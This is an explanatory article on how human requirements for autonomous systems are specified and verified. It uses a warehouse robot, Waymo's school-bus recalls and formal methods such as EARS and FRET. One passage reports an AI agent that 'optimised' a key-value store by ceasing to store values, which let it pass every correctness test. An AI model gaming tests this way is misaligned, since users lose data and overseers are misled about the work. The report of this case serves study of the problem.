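# Translating human goals and requirements into software for autonomous systems, and where the translation breaks down

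## How a stated need becomes software

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out for itself how to achieve the goals people give it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition and distinguishes such systems from merely automated ones. A robot on an assembly line may run without help, but its owners control its surroundings tightly enough to predict everything it does. Driverless cars, delivery robots and inspection drones operate in surroundings that no one controls so tightly.

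The people who want an autonomous system rarely build it. They describe what they want in ordinary language, and developers turn the description into code, training data and tests. A stakeholder is anyone with a say or an interest in how the system behaves, including users, bystanders and regulators. The procurer is the person or body that buys the system, often for others to use. Several people handle the description between the first request and the finished software, and its meaning can change with each of them.

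### One request, followed through

Suppose the order pickers in a warehouse, who walk the aisles filling carts, hear that robots will soon share the floor with them and ask that the robots "give way to people". The case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary.

The pickers expect to have right of way. Someone pushing a full cart does not want to slow down, and expects the robot to be out of the aisle, or tight against the shelving, by the time they meet. Nobody says this, because it is obvious to anyone who works there. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge, meaning what people know and rely on but do not state.

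The procurer, the company's purchasing manager, has to consider accident reports and an insurer, and her tender asks for robots that "yield to pedestrians so as to avoid collisions". This turns a request about who goes first into one about injury. She would find support for this change in the safety literature. The final draft of ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international safety standard for driverless trucks, has a clause headed "Detection of persons in the path" and another on tests for that detection.

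An analyst at the manufacturer writes the requirements document. "Yield" is hard to test, so he writes "The robot shall stop when a person is in its path." Replacing "yield" with "stop" would hardly matter in a wide hall, but a stopped robot is an obstacle in an aisle two metres across.

Next, an engineer writes the specification. The software has no direct access to persons or paths, only to readings from cameras and a laser scanner, and it can control only the wheels. The engineer therefore writes that when the detector reports a person within 1.5 metres straight ahead, the software shall stop the wheels within half a second. "Person" now means whatever the detector labels as one, and "path" means a strip of floor in front of the robot. A picker backing out of a side aisle is outside that strip until the last moment.

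The programmers have to decide when the robot may move again, which no document mentions, and they choose two seconds after the last detection. Other developers train the detector on recordings from the manufacturer's own building, where people stand and walk, so it often misses somebody crouching at a bottom shelf. When a picker crouches in front of a halted robot, the detector stops registering them, and two seconds later the robot starts moving.

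The testers work from the specification. In every trial, a colleague walks towards the robot down a clear corridor and the robot stops in time. There is a further danger if one person or AI agent writes both the code and the tests. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that code and tests based on the same misreading will agree with each other, so the tests will pass. They did not test this directly, but they ran a related experiment in which AI agents wrote correct programs and the researchers then planted 46 faults across three services. The agents' own tests caught fewer of these faults than tests written by a second agent that started afresh from the specification. The second agent also found ambiguities in the specification, though it sometimes marked correct behaviour as wrong.

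On its first day in the warehouse, the robot meets a picker with a full cart halfway down an aisle. It stops and stays where it is, and the picker backs the cart out.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Some change of wording was unavoidable, however careful the people in this chain were. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows why with the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo.

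A requirement, in their scheme, concerns the world outside the machine. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The controlling software cannot sense an entry. It receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin and another when somebody pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the mechanism. A specification states what the software must do with those signals and commands.

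Facts about the turnstile connect the requirement to the specification. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, each push admits one visitor, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, software that promptly locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins will keep entries from exceeding payments. Such facts are called domain assumptions. They must hold for the specified software to meet the requirement, but the software does nothing to make them true. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, they enter the zoo without paying even though the software has met its specification.

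Sion and April put the scheme, which they take from Zave and Jackson, into two formulas:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

R is the requirement, S the specification, W the domain assumptions and P the program. The left side means that the requirement holds whenever the specification and the assumptions both hold. The right side means that the program satisfies the specification.

Jackson and Zave also give three rules that a requirement must obey to serve as a specification. It may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may depend only on what has already happened. "Give way to people" breaks all three. The request mentions people, but the robot's software receives only sensor readings. The software does not control where anybody walks. And whether the robot is in a picker's way depends on where the picker goes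 next. Somebody has to replace the request with a different statement, and each candidate relies on assumptions, such as that pickers walk upright and approach from the front.

### Passing verification, failing validation

Engineers verify that the software meets its specification, and validate that the specification, or the finished system, is what the stakeholders wanted. In NASA's guidance for its engineers, verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation shows that it accomplishes "the intended purpose in the intended environment". The warehouse robot passes verification because its wheels stop within half a second of a detection at 1.5 metres, but it fails validation if a picker has to reverse.

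In *What are requirements?*, Easterbrook (2004) divides validation into two questions: whether the developers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant facts about the software's surroundings. His example is software that opens a door when someone enters a password. It may work perfectly in an office but fail in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

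All of this can be done before the product is finished. *System Validation*, by Faisandier and Adcock, describes validating a system requirement as checking that it correctly translates what the stakeholder asked for into the supplier's language, and lists leaving validation to the end of a project as a common mistake. If the analyst had read "The robot shall stop" aloud to three pickers, one of them would probably have asked where it should stop.

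Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) at Woven by Toyota wanted their delivery robot to move through apartment hallways safely, smoothly and politely. *Look Further* describes a pilot in which ten participants encountered a robot that either stopped some way off, kept to one side throughout, or moved from the middle of the corridor to the side as the person approached. Stopping generally scored lowest and moving aside scored highest. Participants found moving aside uncomfortably close at 6 metres, and some found it confusing at 10, so the team chose 8.

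They then ran a study with 42 participants. In a straight hallway, people rated moving aside at 8 metres above stopping at 1.2 metres, slowing at 1.2 metres and ordinary short-range avoidance, on all three aims. At blind corners, no behaviour did significantly better than another. The larger study changed the distance and the manoeuvre together, so it cannot separate their effects. The pilot suggests that the manoeuvre matters, since people disliked the robot that stopped even though it did so from 6 metres or more, but it had only ten participants. However, in an earlier web survey that Shiba and colleagues cite, people who watched video clips of passing robots rated stopping the most polite. What counts as polite seems to depend on the robot, the corridor and perhaps whether people are in the corridor or watching a video.

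In the same project, much of the social aim ended up in engineering details. The team implemented "politeness" as a distance of 8 metres and a move to the left, the customary side in Japan. They trained part of the person detector on one hour of data they had collected in an office, though the robot would work in apartment buildings.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Validation failures come in two kinds, which *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement gap and the model gap. The requirement gap is the difference between what stakeholders want and what the written requirements specify. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the developers assumed and the actual conditions of use. "Model" here means a set of assumptions about the system's surroundings, not a language model.

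Their example of both is a key-value store, a simple database that keeps a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent asked to speed one up made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could compute each one when a request came in. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that the store must keep what its users give it, which Krentsel and colleagues admit they had not thought to do either. The model gap was that real users' values are not predictable. Closing one gap would not have closed the other, because the first needed a written requirement and the second a more realistic benchmark.

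In the warehouse, writing "stop" instead of "clear the aisle" is a requirement gap, and a detector tested only on upright people is a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues trace requirement gaps to four sources: omissions, ambiguous phrases, conflicting demands, and wishes that change after the requirements are written.

A mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its stated requirements under every condition the developers wrote down. Better proofs do not help with either gap, because the gaps consist of wishes and conditions that the developers did not write down. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed.

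### What a human operator fills in

Conventional software has the same gaps, but they are more serious in autonomous systems because a person who used to bridge them is gone. A forklift driver told to give way to people will pull over and wait for the cart to pass, without needing to be told that stopping in the middle of the aisle does not count. Software acts on what its developers wrote or trained into it. We expect human decision-makers to do what is "reasonable", as Leahy and colleagues observe, but what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements.

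Traffic law relies throughout on human interpretation. The UK Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, use this rule to show that regulations written for people to interpret do not serve as specifications for machines. The Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To specify that rule, a developer has to assume what the other driver will do, and the safety of the whole system then depends on that assumption.

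Leahy and colleagues point out that even a rule with a number in it, "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away", covers how the system perceives a pedestrian, what it decides and how it carries out the decision. Engineers describe these parts in different terms, and checking each part is not enough to check the whole rule. Other aims are difficult even to define. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate".

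Developers can shrink the problem by restricting where the system works. A warehouse, for example, could keep robots and pickers in separate aisles. Farrell and colleagues report that most deployed autonomous systems run under tight limits like this. A second loss, of knowledge that was never written down, is harder to prevent. Experienced programmers fill in what a document omits from their knowledge of the trade and the customer, but Krentsel and colleagues note that the AI agents now writing code often lack that knowledge.

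### How developers write requirements in practice

Most of the evidence on everyday practice is thin, and the most direct source is old. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that developers answered between April and June 2019. Of the 129 people who started it, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or with a related method of building software from models, and 38 of these described 58 autonomous components in detail.

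Respondents described how they specified requirements for 51 components. They reported natural language more than twice as often as any formal notation (a language whose meaning is mathematically defined). For 31 components, they specified requirements the same way as for the non-autonomous parts of the system. When asked how developers had checked the components, respondents most often named simulation, unit and integration tests, and manual review. They mentioned having stakeholders inspect the results only under "other".

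The researchers found respondents through professional contacts, mailing lists and conferences. Of these, 40 per cent worked in the space industry, 16 per cent in aviation and 9 per cent on cars. The space and aviation industries build a lot of safety-critical software, so formal notation may well be rarer elsewhere. Only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning, so the sample is a poor guide to robots whose behaviour comes largely from training data. The researchers are repeating the survey.

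### Four views of the trouble

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these failures. Some blame the wording of requirements, and argue that developers need a more precise language because ordinary sentences can have more than one valid reading. Others blame domain assumptions, facts about the system's surroundings that nobody thought to state. A third group argues that users, buyers and developers use the same words for different things and do not find out until the system is running. A fourth holds that people cannot say in advance everything they want from a system, even if their language is precise and they understand one another well.

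## A case in full: robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

From September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Two US agencies investigated, and Waymo sent one of them a written account of what its software had done. The account is short, but it traces the failure to a particular decision in the software, so each of the four views has something specific to explain.

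### What Texas law requires

Most of the publicly documented incidents happened in Austin, Texas. The Texas *Transportation Code* requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that is picking up or dropping off students with its warning signal on. They may proceed only when the bus starts moving again, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the warning signal is turned off. Drivers on the opposite side of a divided road do not have to stop, but a left-turn lane between the two directions does not make a road divided. The fine for a first offence is $500 to $1,250.

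The Texas code is far more exact than "give way to people". The warehouse robot's programmers had to invent a rule for when the robot could move again, but the code lists three conditions for moving again, and a camera could in principle detect each of them.

### How the software came to drive on

The first incident to attract attention took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of it from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car with no safety operator on board that came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm on the other side.

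Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to keep the car from impeding "priority vehicles", which Waymo defines to include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved off to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

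Each rule makes sense on its own. A car should move if it is blocking a city bus, and stay put if it is facing a school bus with flashing lights. According to Waymo, the features for clearing the way had not produced this behaviour until the prediction that triggered them changed in August.

The timing also weakens the common argument that Waymo's accumulated mileage shows its system is safe. NHTSA noted that Waymo's software had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the faulty release. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new that autumn, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. Waymo's own account implies that the failures were new.

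### The fix, and what the school district saw

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on too early. This may be the Atlanta incident, but Waymo gives no location. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing extended stop arms more often, and found the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November.

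Waymo filed the formal recall afterwards, on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations that it connected with the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. With the remedy, the software would no longer prioritise clearing the way over staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out. The update also included other changes to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe in the recall report.

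The Austin school district, which had fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, kept its own count. By 20 November 2025, when its lawyer wrote to Waymo, it had documented 19 violations. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, repeats that figure. At least seven of the 19 are therefore not among Waymo's 12 citations, either because nobody issued a citation for them or because Waymo did not attribute them to the fault it had found.

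*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that five of the violations came after Waymo told the district, on 5 November, that the updates were in place. Installation had only begun that day and took another 12 days, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which makes the violations weaker evidence against the fix. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

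The later violations are harder to attribute to a slow installation. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told Ekbatani that there were "another two or three violations" after the test. By mid-January the total was 24.

Hafezizadeh also said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. At an ordinary stop sign, a driver stops and then goes when the way is clear, which is the wrong thing to do at a school bus. Koopman gives this difference in meaning as an example of what a system based on machine learning could get wrong, though he says he is not diagnosing these incidents. Waymo's explanation concerns cars that yielded first and then moved off, so it does not cover any cars that never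 began to stop.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On the morning of 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus, and this time a person was involved. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the sequence of events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate.

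The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was a clear day. The Waymo car, which was empty, was coming the other way. Only a left-turn lane separated the two directions, so the law required oncoming traffic to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

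Waymo's cars can send questions to remote workers, who give information or advice but do not drive. This car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them ordinary passenger cars, and nobody crashed.

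The sequence does not look like the fault in the recall. The car stopped and did not move until a person had wrongly told it that there was no bus with active signals. The order of events suggests that this answer caused the car to move, though the NTSB has not yet determined whether it did. If so, changing the priority of the two rules could not have prevented the movement, because the software had false information about the signals that the rule depends on.

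The NTSB has not explained the worker's answer either. Its preliminary report leaves open what the worker could see, how long they had and what they took the question to mean. It is also unclear whether the car would have stayed put without an answer. Forty days before the incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote workers around school buses, and the criteria by which they or the software could decide to proceed. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

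### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's statement in the filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed, and the query is meant to establish whether it was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

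The cars could have become much better at stopping even though most of the incidents came after the repair, because that period was much longer. The repair was finished only about two months after the faulty software's wide release, and NHTSA had nearly a year after that to record further incidents. Measuring any improvement would require the number of incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and in December 2025 it asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

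The public tallies do not show such a majority. Austin had 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and 24 by mid-January, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports six in Atlanta. Even if all six in Atlanta came after the repair, more incidents would have happened before it than after. NHTSA must either know of incidents missing from these tallies or be counting only some of Austin's.

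According to Bot Mutiny, Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, at least in Austin, where cameras on the buses would catch most violations. In Atlanta, as Koopman points out, reports depend on somebody seeing the car. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

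Two further recalls followed on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. NHTSA had published a recall earlier that year for cars entering closed freeway construction zones, and California had just barred Waymo from its freeways over such incidents.

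The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, in the collision that led to this recall, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The warehouse robot behaved similarly when its detector lost the crouching picker. Waymo completed the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes when it announced the recalls.

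### Where each view would look

The prompt of 12 January is a clearer case of imprecise wording than the two rules are. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. With the two rules, a formal notation would have let Waymo's developers write down which one gives way, and perhaps find the conflict before the release. But wording may not have been the problem there, because the law was already precise. Waymo has also not said publicly whether its software follows written rules here or learned the behaviour from examples, in which case there may have been no sentence to correct.

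On the second view, the developers left out the fact that a school bus with its lights flashing is not waiting for anyone to get out of its way. Any local driver knows this, but the software calculated that it was blocking the bus. The developers made another domain assumption in the remote prompt, that the worker would answer correctly. Waymo may also have lacked knowledge of the buses themselves. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a company statement that mentions collecting data with the Austin district on "various light patterns and conditions". If NHTSA finds that misread lights caused most of the later incidents, this view will be much stronger.

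The third view, that groups use words differently, explains the quarrel better than it explains the original fault. The district wanted a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, while Waymo spoke of improvement. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". Waymo's safety board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. By that standard a few violations may be acceptable, but the district considers each one a failure. NHTSA used a third definition, which includes passing a bus whose stop arm has only begun to extend. But Waymo's engineers treated the behaviour as a fault as soon as they found it, so it is hard to believe that they had misunderstood what the law required.

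Those who think that no advance statement of requirements is complete would cite this case because a new way of predicting traffic disrupted a rule about stopping that the developers had no evident reason to revisit, and more incidents followed the repair. They would have Waymo plan from the start to revise its requirements once the cars are on the road. But the situation was not unusual, which weakens their argument. School buses appeared in both rules, and testing the August release beside a stopped bus might have exposed the conflict. Waymo has not disclosed whether it ran such a test.

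## The view that requirements need a precise language

The two aims that conflicted in Waymo's software were to stay stopped for a school bus and to move out of a priority vehicle's way. Both are easy to state in English, and some researchers think that is the problem. Ordinary sentences leave choices open, and someone later in development makes those choices without realising it. These researchers, called formalisers here, want requirements written in a language so restricted that each sentence has only one meaning, or in a notation that a computer can check.

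The case for a precise language starts with how people read. A statement is ambiguous if competent readers can validly understand it in more than one way, but a reader who has found one sensible meaning seldom looks for a second. Berry, Kamsties and Krieger call this unconscious disambiguation in *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (2003). A reader who doesn't notice the second meaning won't ask which is right, and will build the first, test it and report in good faith that it does what the document requires.

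*Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) shows how this happens with a rule for water pumps, taken from earlier work by Parnas, Asmis and Madey. The software had to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Water in a tank moves in waves, so "the level" over four seconds could be the mean, the median, the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that there was a choice. With large, fast waves, the water dips below 100 metres every few seconds, so the pumps keep running while the water is dangerously high. In many other branches of engineering, the root mean square would have been the standard reading.

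Such ambiguities are common in the legal texts that autonomous systems have to obey. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave participants 50 minutes to examine 104 lines of legal text. The participants found 33 ambiguities on average, about one every three lines. They were looking for ambiguities, with a list of types to guide them, so many of the ones they found may never have misled anyone. But finding ambiguities late is expensive. Berry and colleagues estimate that an error costs ten times as much to fix during coding as while requirements are being written, and 200 times as much once the system is in use.

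### Kinds of ambiguity

The examples here are invented, though some follow patterns that Kamsties and colleagues describe.

The simplest kind of ambiguity lies in a single word. "The button shall turn off the robot's alarm" may mean that the button silences the alarm now sounding, or that it also prevents future alarms. Kamsties and colleagues find related meanings like these more troublesome than unrelated ones, such as the two senses of "bank", because readers need more context to tell them apart. Schnieder and Arndt, in *Reducing Natural-Language Ambiguities in Requirements Engineering*, give the German example of a sensor that must be *einfach* to install. The word can mean "easy" or "once", and a sensor that workers can install only once is useless if they later have to move it.

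Other ambiguities come from the structure of the sentence. In "The robot shall report damaged parcels to the supervisor on the loading dock", the phrase "on the loading dock" may describe either the parcels or the supervisor. If it describes the parcels, the robot ignores damaged parcels everywhere else.

Words such as "all", "each" and "a" create ambiguities of scope. "All robots shall have an emergency stop button" could mean one button that halts the whole fleet or a separate button on each robot. A buyer who expects the first and gets the second may not learn until an emergency that no single button stops the fleet.

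A fourth kind is ambiguity of reference, where a word such as "it" could refer to more than one thing. In "If a cyclist passes a bus, the car shall keep two metres away from it", "it" could mean either the cyclist or the bus.

A requirement can also be vague. Schnieder and Arndt explain that an ambiguous sentence has two or more definite readings, whereas a vague one has no reading exact enough to build from. For example, "The car shall pull away smoothly" is vague until somebody sets a limit on acceleration.

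A few everyday words cause many of these problems. Tjong (2008), in *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications*, listed such words from industrial documents, including "all", "any", "and/or", "unless", "only" and "it", and built a program that flags every occurrence so that a person can judge whether it is ambiguous. The program would have missed the problem in the pump rule, which is what "level" means in a tank with waves. Ambiguities like this, which depend on context, seem to be much more common. Kamsties and colleagues report that one requirements document had 4 ambiguities that anyone sensitive to language could spot and 54 that only someone who knew the application or the rest of the document could spot.

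These figures partly support the case for formal languages. Writing the pump rule as a formula requires choosing between the mean and the minimum, and the formula at least shows which was chosen. But the person writing it can choose as unthinkingly as the programmers did. Kamsties and colleagues warn that the result is then an "unambiguously wrong" formal requirement, which the customer may be unable to read well enough to correct.

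### Fixed sentence patterns

The milder of two remedies keeps the requirement in English but sets the order of its parts. Engineers working on aircraft engine control systems at Rolls-Royce developed the best-known version and presented it in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2009). An EARS requirement gives any preconditions first, then any triggering event, then the name of the system, the word "shall" and the response. The opening keyword shows which of five types the requirement belongs to. The table gives examples for a warehouse robot.

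| Type | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always active | none | The robot shall keep its speed below 2 metres per second. |
| Event-driven | When | When a picker presses the stop button, the robot shall stop. |
| State-driven | While | While its battery is below 10 per cent, the robot shall refuse new jobs. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If … then | If the laser scanner fails, then the robot shall stop. |
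| Optional feature | Where | Where the robot has a speaker, the robot shall sound a tone before reversing. |

EARS gives failures their own keyword because, in the experience of Mavin and colleagues, early requirements often omit them. Writers can also combine keywords. For example, when a pilot commands reverse thrust, the engine controller must deploy the thrust reverser if the aircraft is on the ground but must not deploy it in flight. Writers express this as two requirements with the same trigger, each opening with a different "While" clause.

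Mavin and colleagues tried the patterns on a section of the European certification rules for aircraft engines. They rewrote 36 requirements as 47, and the average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. They had counted eight kinds of problem in the original text. Five disappeared, including untestable and needlessly complex requirements, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness became less common.

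The trial was small, and it was not independent because the team adjusted the patterns until they fitted this document and then judged the results itself. One of its rewritten requirements is "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations." This is much clearer than the original, but it does not specify how much oscillation is unacceptable. EARS fixes the structure of a sentence but lets the writer fill in each part with any English wording.

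### From sentence to formula

FRET, a free tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, goes further. Its users write in a controlled natural language called FRETish, and the tool turns each sentence into a formula. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (2020), describe the parts of a FRETish sentence, which apart from the fixed word "shall" are these five:

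- The **scope** restricts the requirement to part of the system's operation, for example "in roll hold mode" for an autopilot. Without a scope, the requirement applies throughout.
- The **condition** is what brings the requirement into play.
- The **component** is the part of the system that must comply.
- The **timing** is when it must comply, for example "immediately", "always" or "within 10 seconds".
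- The **response** is what must then be true.

Only the component and the response are compulsory.

The formulas are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. It treats a run of the system as a sequence of moments, and a statement such as "the car is stopped" is either true or false at each moment. The formulas use three temporal operators: G p means that p is true now and at every later moment, F p means that p is true now or at some later moment, and X p means that p is true at the next moment. They also use → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not".

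The rule "stay stopped while a school bus shows its signals" then has three forms. In EARS it is state-driven:

While a school bus is showing its signals, the car shall remain stopped.

In FRETish, with short names for the two facts involved, it becomes:

whenever bus_signals the car shall immediately satisfy stopped

The formula for that sentence is:

G (bus_signals → stopped)

At every moment, if the bus is showing its signals, the car is stopped.

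Small changes to the FRETish sentence have large effects. Suppose the engineer writes "when" instead of "whenever". In FRETish, "when" means the same as "upon", and the requirement applies only at the moment the condition becomes true:

(bus_signals → stopped) ∧ G ((¬bus_signals ∧ X bus_signals) → X stopped)

The first part covers a bus whose signals are already on at the start of the run, and the second covers signals that come on later. A car that is stationary when the lights begin to flash and drives off a second later satisfies this formula. It has treated the bus like a stop sign, as an Austin school official said Waymo's cars did. If the engineer instead writes "whenever" but leaves out "immediately", the timing defaults to "eventually". The formula then becomes G (bus_signals → F stopped), which allows the car to pass the bus as long as it stops later.

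All three sentences look like reasonable English versions of the rule. FRETish gives each of them one meaning, which may not be the one an English speaker expects, so FRET also shows the user a plain explanation, a diagram and a simulator in which they can switch the signals on and off and see whether the requirement holds.

Even the intended formula is stricter than the English. "Stay stopped" implies that the car has already stopped, but the formula requires it to be stationary the instant the lights come on, even if it was going 30 miles per hour. A complete set of requirements would cover braking separately and use the scope field to limit this rule to cars that have already stopped at a bus. The rest of the example is about a car in that situation.

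### When both rules apply

Now add the other aim: "do not remain stopped while impeding a priority vehicle". The same pattern gives:

whenever impeding the car shall immediately satisfy !stopped

G (impeding → ¬stopped)

In FRETish, the exclamation mark means "not". Both formulas begin with G, so both apply at every moment. When the bus is showing its signals and the car is impeding a priority vehicle, the first rule requires the car to be stopped and the second requires it not to be, so no behaviour satisfies both.

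| Bus signals on | Car impeding | First rule | Second rule | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | silent | silent | stop or move |
| yes | no | stopped | silent | stop |
| no | yes | silent | moving | move |
| yes | yes | stopped | moving | nothing |

The two rules are consistent, since a car can satisfy both as long as the two conditions never occur together. Together they imply G ¬(bus_signals ∧ impeding), or "a car is never impeding anyone while a school bus shows its signals". That is a domain assumption about traffic, and the software cannot make it true. It is therefore useful to check whether any software could satisfy the requirements whatever its surroundings do. Engineers call this property realizability, and these two rules lack it. According to the project page for NASA's *FRET*, the tool has built-in checks for conflicts between requirements.

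This is the best argument for formalising requirements, because a check can find a conflict without anyone first imagining the situation in which it arises. If Waymo's developers had written the two aims as rules like these, a check would have found the conflict before the August 2025 release, without needing a real bus or a test drive.

But whether it finds the conflict depends on how they write the rules. "Do not remain stopped" could also mean that the car must move off at some point, which gives G (impeding → F ¬stopped). A car that waits for the bus to finish and then clears the way satisfies both this version and the first rule, which conflict only if the signals never turn off. FRET would produce this version if the engineer left out "immediately". It is also the more sensible rule, so writing the rules in logic has exposed an ambiguity in the English that was easy to miss.

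The engineer must also tell the checker which facts come from the surroundings and which the software controls. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that its software had determined that its vehicle "may be impeding" another. If an engineer lists "impeding" as something the software controls, the checker finds no conflict, because the software can satisfy both rules by never classifying its vehicle as impeding another.

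One repair is to give way only when no bus is showing its signals:

G ((impeding ∧ ¬bus_signals) → ¬stopped)

The car now stays put in the last row of the table, which matches the order of priority Waymo described in its remedy. The engineer could instead have added "and not impeding" to the first rule, which would also pass the check but produce a car that drives past school buses. People therefore have to decide which rule yields, because logic can show only that one of them must.

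The check also cannot connect the names in the formulas to anything on the road. The name "bus_signals" could stand for flashing red lights, an extended stop arm, or either. Waymo's recall report uses "and/or" here, a term on Tjong's list. If the software wrongly classifies the signals as off, as it may have done after the remote worker's "No", the car can drive past the bus without breaking the formula. Similarly, if the software wrongly calculates that the car is in someone's way, the car will follow the repaired rule by moving off unnecessarily.

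### Requirements with probabilities

Sensors and trained detectors make mistakes, so no developer can meet a requirement that a car must always recognise a school bus. A realistic requirement allows for a rate of failure, which FRET could not express until recently. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (December 2025), Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues added a probability field and the "whenever" condition used above.

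One of their examples comes from RTX, the aerospace group that includes Collins Aerospace and Pratt & Whitney, and concerns an aircraft that takes off by itself. Whenever something is on the runway that should not be there, the software must detect it at the next moment with a probability above 0.99. Without the part that limits the rule to take-off, the formula is:

G (incursion → P>0.99 [X detected])

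The operator P with a bound means that, from this moment, the probability of what follows in the brackets is above 0.99.

Mavridou and colleagues put the probability after "shall" in the sentence, so that in the school bus example it applies to the car's response each time it meets a bus. If the probability came first, it would apply to the whole requirement, giving P>0.99 [G (bus_signals → stopped)]. This means that on more than 99 per cent of trips the car never breaks the rule. If fewer than one trip in a hundred involved a stopped school bus, a car that never stops for one would satisfy the requirement.

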